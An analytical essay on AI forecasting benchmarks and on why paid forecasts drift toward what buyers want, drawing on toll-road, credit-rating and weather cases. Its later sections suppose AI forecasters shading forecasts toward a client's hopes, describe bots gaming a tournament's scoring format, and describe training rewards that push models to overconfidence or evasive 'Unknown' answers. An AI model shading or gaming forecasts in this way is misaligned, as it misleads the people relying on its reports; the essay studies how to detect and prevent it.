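In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. By summer 2026, the gap had shrunk to the equivalent of the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time (*p* = 0.935). But the interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better.

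The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The design avoids several problems with ForecastBench's comparison. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. It also chose the bot team using separate questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through lucky answers on the questions used for the comparison. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Most of the questions resolved within a few months, however, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for years ahead.

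### Calibration, and a mistake that forecasters share

Both rankings use scores that combine calibration with resolution, so a tie doesn't show that the AI is as well calibrated as the humans. Metaculus (2026) provides some separate evidence on calibration, using bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. Recalibrating those forecasts with a single adjustment rule for all their log odds improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Correcting forecasts that were each about 13 percentage points from the right frequency would improve the score by the same amount.

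Newer bots may be better calibrated, partly because many developers now build in a correction. Some also limit how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100%. Among prize-winners in autumn 2025, 47% of the top 15 set such limits, compared with 29% of the lower half. A bot that misreads a question and answers 99% can lose much of a season's gains, so a limit may improve its score even though it makes some justified extreme forecasts too cautious. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still finds AI forecasters too confident at times. De Neufville is a superforecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this fault.

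A small improvement in calibration can change which forecaster appears more accurate. Metaculus describes an AI system whose Brier score on past questions was 0.0999, worse than a human crowd's 0.0952. Recalibration lowered the AI's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's. But nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts, and the system may have found articles written after the outcomes were known.

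Human and AI forecasters can also tie while making the same mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would by the end of the year solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems with million-dollar prizes, and it did. The repeated underestimates are better evidence of miscalibration than this one surprise.

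Forecasts of how quickly AI forecasters would improve also look too slow. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* extended the trend in scores and projected parity in March or May 2027, depending on the scale. July 2026 was well before both dates, though within the margin of error.

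### What a copied price is worth

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant who submitted that price would score about 70.9 on the 0-to-100 scale. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better, so an entrant with no forecasting ability could place about 70th on market questions by copying the price.

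The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Simply copying the price would have scored higher. These models had no access to news, so systems that search for information may depend less on the price.

Dominus also tested each of 527 entrants against the market and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that 442 had done significantly worse and none significantly better. The calculation uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as using the older price that entrants were shown. The newer price is a tougher standard because it was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entrant who copied the older price could be among the 442. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is a fair standard because entrants on this leaderboard can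 use tools.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market. Each result would have been statistically significant if tested alone (*p* = 0.004 and *p* = 0.017). Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked so high on much of the same data.

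For some leading entrants, 40% to 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. These matches suggest copying, though some may be independent, because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 1%, an independent forecaster may well say 1% too. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

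When a market price exists, using it is a sensible way to forecast, and a client may be glad of it. But training an AI to agree with other forecasters can make it less accurate. Metaculus tuned a bot's instructions to bring its answers closer to the human crowd's forecasts. In live competition, the tuned bot scored worse than the original, averaging 2.76 points a question compared with 4.71.

### The argument over the human baseline

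*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters who made them worked largely alone and updated them little, whereas the company's teams discuss questions and revise their answers. It adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend more on a database than on judgement about unusual events.

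The institute had already conceded part of this in its July announcement, where it warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. These would update the baseline, but they wouldn't resolve Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork unless the superforecasters could also work together.

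The baseline may also favor the humans because their score comes from the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed this out and thought it unfair to compare a crowd with a single AI. The objection applies less to the top entry, Cassi's system, because it also combines several models.

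Part of the apparent change in the human score comes from how the scale is calculated. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The 0-to-100 scale depends on the market's average error over all the questions, which had risen by 37%. This lowered everyone's score, so it can't explain why Cassi overtook the superforecasters. But a company could mislead customers by comparing an April score with an August one.

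Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its explanations, the system mentioned relying on market prices. The company argues that such a system can't avoid following markets when they overreact, whereas superforecasters did avoid it after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. That example shows humans can do better than the market, but Good Judgment chose it and was unlikely to pick a failure. The test was also small, since the US central bank normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

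Good Judgment also pointed out in July that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every season, but the two seasons reported since then were nearly tied. Because the professionals could work together and answered the same questions as the bots, those results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's, at least for clearly worded questions about the next few months.

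The AI companies have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Lightning Rod, which develops AI forecasters, used ForecastBench results in a company blog post, *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Some founders also cite trading profits, which are hard for outsiders to check. Neither side's marketing settles the question, but the published methods of both rankings are detailed enough for outsiders to check the main claims.

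### Do the prizes reward exaggeration?

FutureEval's main tournaments each offer $50,000 to bot developers. Metaculus uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines an entrant's peer score as 100 times the difference between their log score and the average of everyone else's. Since entrants can't change the others' scores, the honest forecast still gives the best expected peer score.

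Metaculus turns scores into money slightly differently. Each entrant's share of the prize is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and entrants with a negative total get nothing. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying in proportion to the total itself spread the money too thinly. In past tournaments, squaring would have given the winner an average of 21% of the prize and the top ten 73%.

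Squaring makes risk attractive. A certain total of 300 gives a square of 90,000, while an even chance of 200 or 400 gives an average of 100,000. Suppose a forecaster expects a total of *M* from the other questions. If we ignore the effect on other entrants' shares, the most profitable forecast for one more question satisfies

published odds = honest odds × (*M* + *s*₁) / (*M* + *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the peer score that the published forecast earns if the event happens and *s*₀ is the score if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster believes 70% and everyone else says 50%. With an *M* of 300, the best forecast to publish is about 79%. With 600 it is 73.5%, and with 5,000 it is 70.4%. The rule therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate their disagreement with the crowd, but much less when there are many questions.

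The top ten bots in the spring had totals between about 3,700 and 5,400, so they had almost no reason to exaggerate. Even with an *M* of 300, publishing 79% instead of 70% raises the expected prize by less than 1%. This supports Metaculus's claim that the rule is "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Weak entrants have more reason to gamble because they can't lose money.

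The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for humans. Bots can enter, and on 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. The leader had 661 points, so the squared rule would give entrants in the Cup a stronger reason to exaggerate than the best bots have in FutureEval. But Metaculus doesn't let bots win prizes in the Cup, so an AI company that enters gains only the ranking and the publicity. As in the contests described earlier, a reward for finishing first can still favour bold forecasts over accurate ones. The Cup launched with a separate prize for comments, which Metaculus could award for good reasoning even when the prediction was wrong.

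A company can also improve its best ranking by entering several versions of its system. In the spring tournament, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. If a company entered five equally good bots and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2.5 points above its true level on average. The top ten averages ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, so a gain of that size could move a bot up several places. The real advantage would be smaller because versions of the same system tend to make similar mistakes.

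Some developers have also found ways to score well without forecasting better. On questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, bots put no probability on the values between whole numbers. Humans couldn't easily draw such a spiky forecast on the website. Metaculus changed the format of these questions when it noticed, but the episode shows that developers competing for a ranking will look for gains in the scoring system as well as in their forecasts.

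### From a leaderboard to a paying client

A system that does well over hundreds of live questions can forecast accurately when it is rewarded for accuracy. That record is useful evidence for a client, and much better than an impressive demonstration. It is most relevant if the client's questions, like the tournament's, are clearly worded and resolve within months.

Many clients instead want to know what will happen if they take some action, such as cutting a price or opening a factory. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts at the institute thought AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. A private question about a client's own business also has no market price to start from, so a high score on ForecastBench's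 market questions may overstate how well a system would answer it.

The client may not get the system that earned the ranking. Among prize-winners in autumn 2025, the top 15 developers spent about $1.40 a question on computing, and the lower half spent about $0.50. A provider that answers thousands of questions a day could save money by selling a version that costs less to run under the same name, and the client would find it hard to detect the switch.

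The same system can receive different information from a client than it does in a tournament. Metaculus's own bots receive the question, some background, the rules for deciding the answer and a summary of the news. Their instructions contain nothing about what anyone wants to happen. A client may reveal its hopes, for example by mentioning that the board has already approved a factory. A system that moves its forecasts towards its users' hopes could therefore rank first in every tournament without this fault ever affecting its score.

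## What happens when the buyer of a forecast wants a favourable answer?

Some customers pay for a forecast because they need a particular answer. A company that wants to build a toll road needs a traffic forecast high enough to attract investors, and a company that wants to borrow cheaply needs a good credit rating. In both markets, forecasts have often erred in the payer's favour. Forecasters may have skewed them deliberately, but honest mistakes or the way buyers choose among forecasts can produce much the same record.

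### Rail passengers and road traffic

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, a study first published in 2005, compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. They used the forecast that decision makers had when they chose to build, and the traffic in the first year of operation:

| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
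|---|---|---|
| Actual traffic compared with forecast, on average | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The rail figures leave out two German projects that did far better than forecast. With them included, the average shortfall is 39.5%, which is still very large. The passenger forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was two and a half times the actual number, so its platforms are too long for the trains that now run.

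Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but in both directions, as one would expect from honest uncertainty. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail promoters compete harder for public money and so have more reason to exaggerate. They also collected explanations for the errors. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail, while the main ones for road were technical, such as old traffic counts and housing that developers never built where planners expected it.

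These explanations are weaker evidence than the traffic counts. They cover only 26 rail projects and mix project managers' accounts with earlier researchers' conclusions, so some of the evidence that forecasts were deliberately slanted may be the opinion of people who already suspected it.

Forecasters can also make the same mistake for years without intending to mislead. In Denmark, the average error in road traffic forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. The forecasts were too low because traffic had fallen during the oil crises of the 1970s and forecasters kept assuming low growth after it recovered.

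### Why are toll-road forecasts too high?

Toll roads are a useful comparison because the companies that build them usually have to raise money based on the traffic forecast. Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), written for the Australian government jointly with traffic consultant Robert Bain's firm, describes Bain's results for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels. Actual traffic averaged 77% of the forecast and ranged from 14% to 151%. In an earlier version of the same data, toll roads averaged 76% of forecast traffic and toll-free roads 96%, according to a 2011 review by BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau.

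The size of the shortfall varies by country. First-year traffic was 35% below forecast on 14 Spanish toll roads and 45% below on five Australian ones, but a study of 25 Norwegian toll roads found a gap of only 2.5%.

Financial incentives don't explain the whole difference between forecasts for toll roads and free roads. Tolls also make traffic harder to predict, because the forecaster has to estimate what drivers will pay to save time. BITRE points out that many models use a single average value of time, although a few drivers value their time much more highly than the rest. Suppose a $4 toll saves 15 minutes. If drivers value an hour at $20 on average, the saving is worth $5, and a model based on the average predicts that everyone will take the toll road. If three-quarters of them actually value an hour at $12 and the rest at $44, the average is still $20, but only a quarter will pay. Surveys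 add to the problem, because people say they would pay more than they actually do.

In *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic & Revenue Forecasts*, Bain (2011) warned against blaming every shortfall on bias, and thought that some of the bias might come from the models. Bain also found that forecasters were overconfident. In a survey of consultants, officials and academics, about a third expected traffic forecasts for 20 years ahead to be within 17% of the truth. Population forecasts for small areas, which are only one input to a traffic forecast, have errors of around 25% over that period. Such overconfidence makes the stated range too narrow, but doesn't explain why the central figure is too high.

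Competition can inflate the winning forecast even if every bidder is honest, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a road will carry 50,000 vehicles a day, and five bidders make independent forecasts that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The highest of the five will average about 61,600, and the company that made it can afford to offer the most for the contract. Actual traffic will be about 81% of the winning forecast.

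Experienced bidders should anticipate the winner's curse and become more cautious when they have more rivals. In *The more the merrier?*, Athias and Nuñez (2008) found that the winning forecasts for 49 toll-road contracts were less inflated when more companies bid, whereas naive bidding would have made them more inflated. The caution was weaker where companies could more easily renegotiate the contract. This suggests that some of the high forecasts were deliberate, since a company that expects to renegotiate risks less by promising too much.

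A similar selection happens before the bidding. Governments are more likely to approve projects with high forecasts, so roads whose forecasts are too high by chance are more likely to be built. PPIAF (2016), a World Bank facility that advises governments on infrastructure, calls this the survivor's curse. It probably isn't the main cause of inflated toll-road forecasts, because toll-free roads need approval too and their forecasts are much less inflated.

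PPIAF also describes how a bidder can profit from deliberately inflating a forecast. In a contest won by the lowest toll, a company that expects 50,000 vehicles a day and needs $73 million a year has to charge $4. If it forecasts 62,500 vehicles instead, it can promise the same revenue with a toll of $3.20. If only 50,000 vehicles come, the road earns $58 million a year and its lenders may lose money. The company may still profit overall because it has already made money on construction.

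A forecaster can inflate a traffic forecast without stating anything plainly false. BITRE reproduces Bain's list of 21 ways to do it, such as taking the top of the range for population growth, discarding inconvenient traffic counts as outliers, and assuming that drivers will switch to a new road quickly. Five choices that each add 5% to the traffic together add 28%. Actual traffic would then be 78% of the forecast, which is close to the toll-road average. The winner's curse gave a similar result, so the average shortfall can't show which of the two caused it.

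### The Clem7 tunnel

Court documents from Brisbane record what the forecasters thought before publication, which traffic counts can't show. The Clem7 road tunnel opened in March 2010. Its owner, RiverCity Motorway, had raised money from investors in 2006 using forecasts by the engineering firm AECOM. According to Bacon (2016), in *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, an investigation for the Australian site New Matilda, AECOM predicted that daily traffic would pass 60,000 vehicles in the first month and reach 90,000 after half a year. Five months in, daily traffic was 27,000, even though the owner had cut the car toll from a planned $4.28 to $2. RiverCity collapsed in February 2011.

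AECOM prepared two sets of forecasts, a "base" set and a more conservative "bank" set for lenders. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016) records that the offer document gave investors the base forecasts but left out the bank forecasts, which were in AECOM's full report.

Bacon quotes emails that became evidence in the case. In 2005, Alan Broadbent, a transport planner at AECOM, wrote that the lower forecast was the most realistic and that the base case used more aggressive assumptions. The next year, Broadbent noticed that the lower forecast had disappeared from a presentation to investors. A banker working on the offer replied that it wasn't relevant to investors, because the project's promoters had calculated investors' returns from the base case. Soon after the offer document came out, another AECOM modeller, Denis Johnston, wrote that the promoters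 were driving the forecasters "to the very edge on every possible factor", though the assumptions were still plausible. He added that working with them was "so far not all that bad for business".

If the emails are representative, investors saw a forecast that at least one forecaster thought less realistic than another in the same report. This is much better evidence of shading than a high average error. But Bacon also notes that even the lower forecast turned out far too high, so shading can't explain the whole shortfall.

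The emails give mainly AECOM's side, and AECOM was trying to make the promoters share the cost of the claim. The executive whom the emails criticise most had not given evidence. No court decided whether the forecasts were misleading. The 696 investors in the case settled for A$121 million with no admission of liability, according to *River City Motorway*, a page by Omni Bridgeway, which funded their claim. TransportXtra's *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts* quotes AECOM as saying it was "neither legally nor ethically responsible" for investors' losses.

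InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that, in a separate case in 2015, AECOM paid A$280 million to RiverCity's creditors and stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. By Bacon's account, the fee for the traffic modelling had been A$2.7 million, so even a 1% chance of such a payment would have had an expected cost greater than the fee. But AECOM paid nine years after the forecast, while the promoters could offer or withhold the next contract straight away.

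A promoter can also reward a high forecast directly. Oxera lists large success fees for traffic consultants among the conditions that often accompany inflated bids. Bacon describes a dispute in New York in which the insurer Syncora accused the bank Macquarie of secretly paying AECOM such fees on American toll roads. Macquarie acknowledged the payments but said Syncora had never asked about them. The two sides settled in 2013.

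### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, then, borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and rose to match them after it switched to charging issuers. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at the time.

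Because the comparison uses the same bonds, a change in the economy or in borrowers' quality can't easily explain the rise. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the payment changed the ratings. It doesn't show that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P could have been too strict before 1974. Researchers would have to compare the ratings with later defaults to find out.

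*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, a study of Indian companies, found that credit rating agencies gave ratings about 0.3 notches higher to companies that also bought other services from them, where a notch is the smallest step on the scale. Those companies then defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Both effects increased with the amount the company paid. Ratings are grades rather than probabilities, but these results are close to a direct measurement of miscalibration in favour of the client.

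Ratings can matter even more to a borrower whose loan becomes more expensive when its rating falls. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) puts the market for loans that depend on ratings alone at $900 billion. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers when a downgrade would raise their interest. The effect was stronger for an agency's most profitable clients, and it continued after the agencies' settlements with the US government. The banks that made the loans knew most about the conflict of interest. They priced it in and sold the affected loans on more often. The buyers of those loans allowed for it less, so the banks could pass the rest of the cost on to them.

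Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't remove the problem. Egan-Jones, a smaller US agency, sells its ratings to subscribers, many of whom already own bonds. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that when more subscribers held a company's securities, the agency rated the company more favourably, was slower to downgrade it and was less accurate about it. A generous rating lets an institution hold riskier bonds with higher expected returns, so the subscriber may want one as much as the issuer does.

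The source of payment does not predict which rating agency is more accurate overall. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared S&P and Fitch, which charge issuers, with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An agency's skill and its concern for its reputation evidently matter too.

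An AI forecaster that sells directly to its readers may therefore still face this pressure. A reader may be a manager who needs a high sales forecast to get a project approved, just as an institution may need a high rating to be allowed to buy a bond.

### How to be the most accurate weather forecaster

Buyers who do want accuracy often have to rely on figures that the seller chooses to advertise. AccuWeather, a US weather company, hosts ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* on its website. The analysis covers more than 120 million forecasts from 2015 to 2018 and ranks AccuWeather first for both temperature and rain. ForecastWatch belongs to Eric Floehr, one of the three researchers behind the larger study of The Weather Channel.

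ForecastWatch sorted the rain forecasts into eleven groups, from 0% to 100%. For each group it measured the gap between the forecast and how often it rained or snowed, then averaged the eleven gaps. AccuWeather's average was 8.58 percentage points and The Weather Channel's was 8.72. Each group counts equally, however many forecasts it contains. AccuWeather's lead comes mainly from its 40% and 50% forecasts. Without the 40% group, The Weather Channel would lead with an average of 8.26 to AccuWeather's 9.20.

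The method also measures only calibration, so a provider that forecast the base rate every day would have beaten every company in the ranking.

The winner depends on the measure. AccuWeather had the smallest average error for wind speed, but its rival Foreca had the smallest bias. For daily high temperatures, AccuWeather's lead over The Weather Channel was 0.04°F, too small for customers to notice. With so many measures available, several companies could each truthfully claim to be the most accurate at something, though ForecastWatch does not say that AccuWeather chose the measures.

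In the ForecastWatch data, rain or snow followed The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts 37% of the time, so the company was now understating small chances of rain. The other four providers with rain forecasts did the same. Part of the gap may arise because ForecastWatch counted precipitation at any time in 24 hours, which would make a forecast meant only for the daytime look too low. The forecasts were also for places around the world, up to five days ahead. Even so, the data don't support the idea that weather companies in general still exaggerate the chance of rain.

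### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned in 2021 that a seller's accuracy figures can be far from the results in use. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplied a model that estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

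Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

The gap isn't evidence that Epic inflated its figures, because the tests used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, and a model often does worse in a hospital it wasn't built for. The measure also covers only how well the model ranks patients, so neither figure shows whether 20% of the patients given a 20% risk developed sepsis. The hospitals were wrong to assume that the developer's figures would hold for their own patients.

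The 2021 results are for an older version of the product, which Epic reworked in 2022, advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. From 2025, US rules also required developers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how they had tested such models. Hospitals are better placed than many buyers of forecasts to check the model themselves, because they usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis.

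### How do buyers choose an AI forecaster?

Most contracts for AI forecasts are private, so there is little public evidence on how often buyers score the forecasts against outcomes. Government rules are easier to inspect. In April 2025, the White House told US federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to monitor its performance afterwards. But it largely let agencies choose the measures, so an agency could comply without calculating a Brier score. The instructions would also often not cover forecasts of office costs or demand for a service.

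A company might try an AI forecaster for a few months, ask its staff what they thought of it and then decide whether to renew. Staff would mostly judge the forecasts before they knew the outcomes, as raters do in preference training, and only the quickest questions would have resolved by the time the company decided. The manager who makes the renewal decision may also have used the forecasts to win approval for a project.

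Oxera associates inflated toll-road bids with conditions that include contests that reward high projections regardless of accuracy, participants with short-term aims, and a lack of independent checks on the forecast. Some of these conditions could easily recur when clients buy forecasts from AI providers. A provider that depends on renewals has a short-term aim, and it may never learn how its forecasts turned out unless the client tells it.

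The claim that buyers will choose AI forecasters that please them is still a prediction. Direct evidence would show that, among equally accurate systems, buyers renewed more contracts with those that gave more welcome forecasts, but no such data appear to be public. The closest documented case is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released partly because users liked it, but those users were rating a general assistant, not buying forecasts.

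There is also good reason to doubt the prediction, because a buyer who loses money when a forecast is wrong has a reason to want an accurate one, even if it is unwelcome. The Clem7 promoters could pass that risk to investors, but a shop that orders too many coats has to sell them at a loss. This protection is weaker inside a large company, where the manager who orders the forecast may have changed jobs by the time shareholders pay for the mistake.

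AI forecasters are also easier to test than traffic consultants. A consultant may forecast only a few roads in a decade and wait years for each result, whereas a buyer can give an AI system hundreds of questions that resolve within weeks. Generating the forecasts costs little, so the main obstacle is writing clear questions and recording the answers.

The low cost of AI forecasts also makes it easy to shop for a favourable answer. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and a manager asks five honest AI systems about it. If their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the highest of the five forecasts will average about 59%. A manager who shows the board only that forecast will usually overstate the chance, an example of the winner's curse, even if no provider has shaded its forecast. Real systems share much of their training data and tend to make similar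 errors, so the gain from shopping would be smaller. Still, the board could not tell how many systems the manager had asked.

### Could a pilot detect the shading?

Even a buyer who scores every forecast may need a surprisingly long record to detect bias. Suppose a system shifts every forecast ten percentage points towards the outcome the client hopes for. The questions are independent, and each outcome has a 50% chance. An unbiased rival always forecasts 50%, while the biased system forecasts 60% when the client hopes for the event.

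If the client gets its wish, the shading system has a Brier score of 0.16 on that question and the rival has 0.25, so the shading system does better by 0.09. If the client is disappointed, the scores are 0.36 and 0.25, and it does worse by 0.11. Both results are equally likely, so on average shading costs 0.01 a question. But the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of 0.10, ten times as large. After *n* questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.10/√*n*, and the expected gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors when

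0.01 = 1.96 × 0.10/√*n*

which gives an *n* of about 384. Even with that many questions, the buyer would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, because luck pushes the observed gap below its expected value half the time. To detect the shading four times out of five, the buyer would need about 785.

A better test has the buyer record the hoped-for outcome of each question in advance, then measure how far the forecast erred in that direction. This signed error averages 0.10 for the shading system, with a standard deviation of about 0.50, so the average reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 96 questions. An 80% chance of detecting the bias requires about 196 questions. The ordinary mean error would work less well if the buyer hoped for some events and feared others, because the errors would partly cancel.

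The number of questions depends heavily on the size of the shading and on how uncertain the outcomes are. These are the numbers at which the expected effect reaches 1.96 standard errors:

| True chance of the hoped-for outcome | Shading | Comparing Brier scores | Testing the signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 384 | 96 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,537 | 384 |
| 10% | 10 points | 138 | 35 |

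The signed test always needs a quarter as many questions. Shading is easiest to catch when the client hopes for something unlikely, because an honest forecaster's results then vary less. All these figures assume independent outcomes. Fifty sales forecasts for branches of the same shop give far less evidence than fifty independent questions, since one bad winter could affect every branch.

A typical pilot could easily end with only 20 outcomes. In the example with ten points of shading, the honest system would then have the better Brier score 59% of the time, the shading system would have the better score 25% of the time, and the two would tie 16% of the time. The buyer would learn little from either system winning, but would have seen from the start that one system gave the more welcome answer to all 20 questions. The buyer would therefore decide mostly on other impressions, such as the explanations,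 the price and how encouraging the forecasts were.

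## What would keep an AI forecaster calibrated?

A short pilot will rarely catch a forecaster that shades its forecasts, so it makes sense to remove the reasons for shading beforehand. Developers can train the AI on outcomes and hide the client's hopes from it. Buyers can pay for accuracy, insist on complete records and make their own corrections to the forecasts. Training on outcomes has the most experimental support, but it can't stop someone from changing the forecast later.

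### Training on outcomes

Preference training rewards a forecast before anyone knows whether it was right. A developer can instead train the model on questions whose outcomes are known but too recent for it to have learned, and set the reward to the negative of the Brier score. A forecast of 70% then gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Because the Brier score is proper, an honest forecast has the highest expected reward, and the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

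Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small open model this way on questions from Polymarket, with news headlines from before each forecast. The final version also learned from 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts for each answer. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score |
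|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.089 | 0.215 |
| After training | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model of 2024 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Polymarket price | 0.043 | 0.151 |

Better calibration was probably the smaller part of the gain. It would explain only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement in Brier score if every forecast had been wrong by the average amount. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod, the AI forecasting company, which has an interest in the method. Lightning Rod also reports cutting calibration error by about 70% in a model that predicts clinical events from patients' notes.

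A small technical choice in training can make a model overconfident even when the reward is proper. In a common training method, the model answers each question several times, and the software divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose the right forecast is 90% and the model tries both 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, 100% scores worse by 0.19. On average 90% is better, because the rare loss is so large. But dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size, as in a contest where only first place counts. The 100% forecast still scores better nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues used this method, 39.3% of forecasts fell within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

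In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live questions. They used up to 500 new questions a day, each due to resolve the next day. Calibration error fell gradually over eight days of training. But the researchers discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. Discarding them could teach a model the wrong probabilities if answers are more often available when the event happens. Suppose the event happens on 30 of 100 questions, and answers are available on time for 27 of those 30 but only 37 of the other 70. The event then happens on 42% of the questions left in the training data, and a model that learns this rate will forecast 12 points too high on average.

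Training on forecasting questions can help larger models too. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter open model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The final score was slightly better than those of the leading general models in the comparison, but the post gives no separate figure for calibration.

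When an AI has to choose its own answer, such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister, a Brier reward needs an extra point for a correct answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model for an answer and the probability that it was right. Rewarding only correct answers led to poor calibration. Rewarding only the probability led the model to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Under that reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores just 0.01 on average, so the model gains little by guessing. The extra point raises this average to 0.11 without rewarding exaggerated confidence, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Another proper rule, the log score, can fail completely on such questions. In a test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with it gave an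 invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which is perfectly calibrated but provides no usable forecast.

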